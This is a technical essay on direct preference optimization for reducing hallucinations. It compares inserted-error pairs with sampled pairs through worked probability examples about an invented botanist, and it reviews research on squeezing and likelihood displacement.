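$$\Delta z_t=+\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad \Delta z_f=-\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),\qquad \Delta z_k=0\ \text{ for all other tokens}$$

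Here *m* is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss for the whole pair. The true token's score rises by exactly as much as the false token's score falls, however likely each token was, but their probabilities can change by very different amounts.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "Tartu", the true birthplace of the invented botanist Elin Tarvas. Its most common error is "Tallinn", at 0.30. An editor inserts a different error, "Riga", which the model gives a probability of only 0.002. Each city name is one token, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.198.

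Now suppose that training raises Tartu's score by one unit and lowers the rejected city's score by one unit. This multiplies Tartu's weight by *e*, about 2.72, and divides the rejected city's weight by the same number. If the rejected city is Tallinn, then

$$p(\text{Tallinn})=\frac{0.30/e}{0.50e+0.30/e+0.002+0.198}=\frac{0.110}{1.670}\approx 0.07$$

If the rejected city is Riga, then

$$p(\text{Tallinn})=\frac{0.30}{0.50e+0.30+0.002/e+0.198}=\frac{0.300}{1.858}\approx 0.16$$

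In the second case, Tallinn becomes less likely only because Tartu becomes more likely. Leaving Riga's score unchanged would have given the same 0.16. Still, the usual error loses nearly half its probability, so *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* goes too far in arguing that training on inserted errors does not substantially reduce the model's own errors.

Rejecting Tallinn multiplies the odds of Tartu against Tallinn by *e*², about 7.4, while rejecting Riga multiplies them by *e*. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. With a shift of two units each way instead of one, rejecting Riga also lowers the probability of Tallinn to 0.07. Inserted errors are easy to make, so extra pairs could make up for the smaller change in odds, provided that they cover facts the model gets wrong.

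The next table repeats the one-unit calculation for a fact the model nearly always gets right and one it usually gets wrong. Each cell gives the probabilities of Tartu and Tallinn.

| Before training | After rejecting Tallinn | After rejecting Riga |
|---|---|---|
| 0.970 / 0.020 | 0.993 / 0.003 | 0.989 / 0.008 |
| 0.500 / 0.300 | 0.814 / 0.066 | 0.732 / 0.161 |
| 0.050 / 0.600 | 0.192 / 0.312 | 0.125 / 0.553 |

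In the first row, the model had little left to learn, and either pair improves it by about two points. An editor who picks details at random will use many pairs on facts like this. Sampling mostly avoids this waste, because "Tallinn" appears in a sampled answer only if the model wrote it.

In the last row, Tallinn remains the most likely city after both kinds of training. Tartu overtakes Tallinn after a shift of about 1.2 units if the pair rejects Tallinn, and about 2.5 units if the pair rejects Riga.

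*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* claims more, namely that a model's dominant error stays dominant after training on text from elsewhere. But its proof covers an SFT step, not DPO, and compares the usual error only with tokens other than the one in the training example. In the Tarvas example, it would show that Tallinn stays ahead of some third city while training raises Tartu. It doesn't show that Tallinn stays ahead of Tartu. (The proof also concludes that Tallinn's lead over the third city can't shrink, but this is a sign error. By the paper's own update formula, the lead does shrink.)

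All these calculations assume that training can change each token's score independently. In a real model, the scores come from shared weights, so changing the score for "Riga" also changes the scores of related words. Theorists often make a similar simplification. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the model's internal features fixed, and notes that several effects found in this setting also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

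### Which difference gets the credit?

If two answers differ only in that one says "Tartu" where the other says "Riga", the training signal concentrates on that word. Two sampled biographies may differ in almost every sentence, so irrelevant differences obscure the one that matters, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call a credit assignment problem.

The other claims in a sampled pair weaken the signal about any one error. Suppose two sampled biographies make ten claims each, and one correctly gives the birthplace as Tartu while the other gives Tallinn. Each of the remaining claims is independently true with probability 0.7. A perfect fact-checker that counts true claims would prefer the Tartu biography 60% of the time and the Tallinn biography 22% of the time, with ties in the remaining 18%. DPO would therefore train the model toward "Tallinn" and away from "Tartu" in more than a quarter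 of the usable pairs, which never happens when the pairs are correctly edited.

Across many pairs, the wrong updates partly cancel, and the net update favours true claims. Sampled pairs also give some signal about every claim on which the two answers disagree, while an edited pair covers only the details that the editor changed. But differences that correlate with accuracy do not cancel, so if the more accurate biographies are usually shorter, training on more pairs will teach the model more reliably to write short ones.

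Nearly identical answers have a problem of their own, which starts after the inserted error. Suppose the next word is "in" in both answers. The model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Tartu" but only 0.7 after "Riga", because the false city makes the sentence less predictable. The chosen answer then raises the score of "in" by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 units, and the rejected answer lowers it by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 units. These two changes apply to different contexts, but the contexts are similar, so part of each change carries over to the other. If a share κ of the reduction carries over, the net effect on the chosen answer is

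$$0.1-0.3\,\kappa$$

This is negative whenever κ is more than a third, so the model could become less likely to write the correct text that follows the city. Leaving unchanged words out of the loss would prevent this, much as Mask-DPO leaves out misleading sentences.

### Can a model learn an answer it would almost never write?

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, which introduced OPA-DPO, makes the strongest claim for on-policy data. It argues that DPO can never teach a model a chosen answer that the reference model gives a probability close to zero. The argument is about chosen answers, so it applies to corrections and to injected-error pairs whose chosen answer comes from another writer.

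It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* has moved from another, *Q*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

DPO's underlying objective is to maximize reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. If the reference model's probability of an answer goes to zero while the trained model's stays positive, the divergence becomes infinite, so no reward could justify learning that answer.

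But a language model's probabilities never actually reach zero. Suppose training raises a token from 0.0001 to 0.5 and scales down all the others equally. The divergence is then

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.0001}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9999}\approx 3.9$$

With β at 0.1, the penalty is a moderate 0.39 units of reward. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* argues similarly that the best model only multiplies the reference probabilities by a bounded factor. But that factor can be very large, since a reward advantage of 1 with the same β multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

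The OPA-DPO paper also argues, more convincingly, from the DPO gradient. DPO rewards a relative increase in probability, so a very unlikely answer can become many times more likely, enough to make the loss small, while the model still never writes it. The pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−β*m*), shrinks as the margin *m* grows.

How much this matters depends on how many unlikely words the answer contains. Raising one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 requires raising its score by about 6.9 units. If the false token's score falls by the same amount, *m* is 13.8 and the weight is still 0.20, so training can continue. If a rewritten answer has 40 unlikely tokens and each one's log-probability rises by one unit, the margin is already 40 and the weight has dropped to 0.018, but a token that started at 0.001 has only reached 0.0027. DPO may therefore teach a one-word correction but fail to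 teach a full rewrite.

The paper's measurements fit this to some extent. Its designers took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and measured the average log-probability that the model gave to their tokens. Ordinary DPO hardly changed it, whereas SFT on the corrections followed by DPO raised it considerably. They also measured the KL divergence per token for the 7-billion-parameter model:

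| Change measured | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Original model to DPO alone | 0.039 |
| Original model to SFT | 0.276 |
| SFT model to SFT, then DPO | 0.025 |

DPO moved the model very little from either starting point, even after SFT had made the corrections more likely. One reason may be that the starting learning rate was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO. DPO alone still reduced the model's hallucinations by about a third on one benchmark, so a model can improve without becoming much more likely to write the chosen answers.

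*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* tests this more directly. After a first round of training, the researchers collected pairs of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers. For comparison, they made a second set that kept the rejected answers but replaced the chosen ones with reference answers from the dataset. Before the second round of training, 48.7% of the model's Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object. Training on the pairs with reference answers reduced this to 24.3%, while training on pairs of the model's own answers reduced it to 13.7%.

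The model still improved when trained on off-policy chosen answers, though much less than with its own answers. The experiment can't show that the reference answers' low probability under the model caused this difference, because those answers may also have differed from the model's samples in style and length.

### Where the probability goes

When a rejected answer loses probability, other answers must gain it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that penalising an unlikely answer moves probability to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they called the "squeezing effect".

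The effect follows from the same gradient. Suppose that training only penalises *f*, without raising anything else. With a step of size *s*, the scores change by

$$\Delta z_f=-s\,(1-p_f),\qquad \Delta z_k=+s\,p_k\ \text{ for all other tokens}$$

Penalising one token raises every other token's score in proportion to the probability it already has. In the last row of the earlier table, Tallinn is at 0.60 and Tartu at 0.05. Penalising Riga alone with *s* = 1 would raise Tallinn's score by 0.60 and Tartu's by only 0.05, making Tallinn, the usual error, even more dominant. *SPS* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a penalty on a token of negligible probability barely changes that token but strengthens the leading one.

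With DPO, this does not happen at the word where two answers first differ, because the *p_k* terms cancel there. It can happen later, where the two answers have different contexts and a penalty on a rejected word has no exact counterpart in the chosen answer. Pairs are most exposed when the rejected text contains many words to which the model assigns low probability, as in a clumsy rewrite or another model's answer. A single swapped name adds only one such word, at the point where the terms cancel.

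The DPO loss can fall even while training damages the model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the chosen answer and unrelated alternatives can both lose probability while the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows. *3D-Properties* (2024) also describes the rejected answer's probability falling sharply and probability spreading to answers outside the training data. It found that DPO worked better with answers sampled from the model being trained (on-policy) than with answers from other sources (off-policy).

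Squeezing should be weaker with sampled answers because the model wrote them, so it already gives most of their words a high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point and reports that raising the probability of rejected answers before DPO helps. FactTune-FS does something similar by including the bad samples in its SFT stage.

Another remedy is to give less weight to unlikely rejected answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a "cooling weight":

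$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, ℓ_floor is a threshold, and τ sets how gradually the weight changes around that threshold. The weight approaches zero for answers the model would hardly ever write. The full method, which also includes a modified SFT stage, was tested on general captioning rather than hallucination. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to reference captions, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO.

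The cooling weight would probably miss a well-hidden inserted error. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, replacing two tokens of probability 0.5 with two of probability 0.002 lowers the average only to about −0.78, so the answer as a whole still looks like something the model would write. The weight would have to work token by token to detect the implausible words.

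The rejected answers may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of chosen and rejected answers during DPO. At first, the chosen answers moved the model towards its final behaviour and the rejected ones held it back. Later, the roles reversed. If factuality training follows this pattern, a short training run might show little difference between inserted and sampled errors even if a longer one would.

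### When the chosen answer loses probability too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines "likelihood displacement" as DPO making the chosen answers less probable while its loss improves. The paper first produces the effect with one prompt and one-token answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more probable.

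The free-score calculation rules this out, since it always raises the chosen token. The difference is that a real model computes each token's score by comparing a hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far, with a vector **W**_k that belongs to the token. DPO changes the hidden state as well as the vectors. For every token *k* other than the chosen and rejected ones, Razin and colleagues show that

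$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_k\;\propto\;\mathbf{W}_k\cdot(\mathbf{W}_t-\mathbf{W}_f)\;+\;\text{a term that is the same for all } k$$

Preference training raises the probability of tokens that resemble the chosen token in the ways it differs from the rejected one. "No" and "Never" have much in common. Subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes what they share, presumably including the negative meaning, so the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no.

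This changes the analysis of inserted errors. In a simplified example, each city's vector has just two numbers. The first is 1 for Estonia and −1 for Latvia, and the second is 1 for a provincial town and −1 for a capital. Tartu is then (1, 1) and Tallinn, the usual error, is (1, −1). The table shows how Tallinn is affected when an editor inserts each of three city names. Reval is an old name for Tallinn that the model would rarely write.

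| Inserted city | Its vector | Tartu minus inserted city | Effect on Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Daugavpils | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) | +2 |
| Reval | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | −2 |

These effects exclude the term that all tokens share. As in the earlier calculation, rejecting Riga has no direct effect on Tallinn. Rejecting Daugavpils, a provincial town in Latvia, teaches the model to prefer Estonian places, which helps Tallinn. Rejecting Reval hurts Tallinn, although the model would almost never have written "Reval". An inserted error that the model is unlikely to make can therefore still reduce its usual error, if the model represents the two similarly.

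For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES. It adds up the hidden states over the chosen answer to get **H**_c, does the same for the rejected answer to get **H**_r, and compares them:

$$\text{CHES}=\mathbf{H}_c\cdot\mathbf{H}_r-\lVert\mathbf{H}_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. In the UltraFeedback dataset, training on a group with a higher score always lowered the probability of the chosen answers more. Training on pairs with low scores made the chosen answers more probable.

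If two answers are nearly identical, **H**_c and **H**_r are almost equal and the score is close to zero. Two different answers of the same length will usually score lower because their hidden states overlap less. This suggests that injected-error pairs carry a high risk of displacement. But in Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of characters by which two answers differed did not predict displacement. Those tests used ordinary preference data, which probably contained few pairs that differ in only a word or two, so the risk for inserted errors is still uncertain.

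Sampled pairs can also weaken the behavior they are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on the same requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. So did using answers written by other models, which were off-policy but differed more clearly.

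For biographies, displacement does harm if the probability moves to a false claim such as "Tallinn", but not if it moves to another wording of the same facts. Two sampled biographies that differ only slightly in accuracy could resemble the pairs of refusals, which is a reason to require a clear gap between their scores.

### When do fresh samples help?

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that on-policy sampling, in which the model writes its own training answers, helped most when the model was unlikely to write the best answers.

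In one set of experiments, the reward depended only on an answer's length. When it favoured the shortest possible answers, which the model rarely wrote, frequent new samples led to faster learning and better results, and DPO on fresh samples did best. Fresh sampling made little difference, and all the methods performed similarly, when the reward favoured the average length in the data, about 203 tokens, which the model's answers already tended to have.

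For birthplaces, this suggests that the source of the pairs matters little when Tartu is already the most likely answer, and more when Tallinn is much more likely. But sampling can raise Tartu's probability only if Tartu appears in a sample. If that probability is 0.50, ten biographies that each name a birthplace will almost certainly include Tartu at least once. At 0.05 the chance is 40%, and at 0.005 it is 5%. An editor can supply the correct city in all three cases, but if the model has barely learned the fact, doing so risks teaching it to guess.

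In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, "on-policy" mainly refers to how recently the model wrote the answers, which is slightly different from whether the errors were sampled or inserted. In their AlpacaFarm experiments, for instance, even the fixed preference pairs came from the model's own starting version. The results therefore support collecting new samples during training more than they support choosing one stored batch of pairs over another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that DPO's solutions and learning speed depend on the quality and range of the sampled answers.

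Tajwar and colleagues again found a problem with on-policy pairs that off-policy pairs avoided. When they trained a small Pythia model on pairs of its own samples, the chosen answers became less probable along with the rejected ones. When they trained Mistral-7B on off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. They suspect that this is because UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of different ability, which makes the two answers more distinct.

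### When an inserted error works like a sampled one

The DPO loss depends on the words in a pair and the probabilities the models give them, and not on who wrote them. If an editor happens to produce exactly the text that the model would have sampled, training has exactly the same effect. An inserted error should therefore come close to a sampled one under these conditions:

- The model often gets that detail wrong. If it already gives the true city a probability of 0.97, there is little to gain.
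- The false detail is the model's usual error, or one that the model represents in a similar way, as with Reval and Tallinn.
- The text before the error is something the model would write. Training after "She first saw the light of day in" may only partly carry over to "She was born in".
- The true detail is one that the model sometimes produces on its own.

An editor can check most of these conditions without a fact-checker, as long as the original answer is reliable. The editor gives the model the trusted answer up to each name, date or place and records the probabilities of the continuations. If the true detail is clearly the most likely, the editor leaves it alone. Otherwise, the editor replaces it with the most likely false continuation. In the worked example, this procedure would replace "Tartu" with "Tallinn" instead of "Riga". The editor would need to rule out continuations such as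 "Estonia", which would be likely but also true.

Plausible errors also worked better in experiments by Adams and colleagues on summaries and by Lu and colleagues on images, though neither group tested facts that a model has to recall from memory. Sampled pairs can teach a model to leave a detail out, which even a perfectly chosen inserted error can't do.
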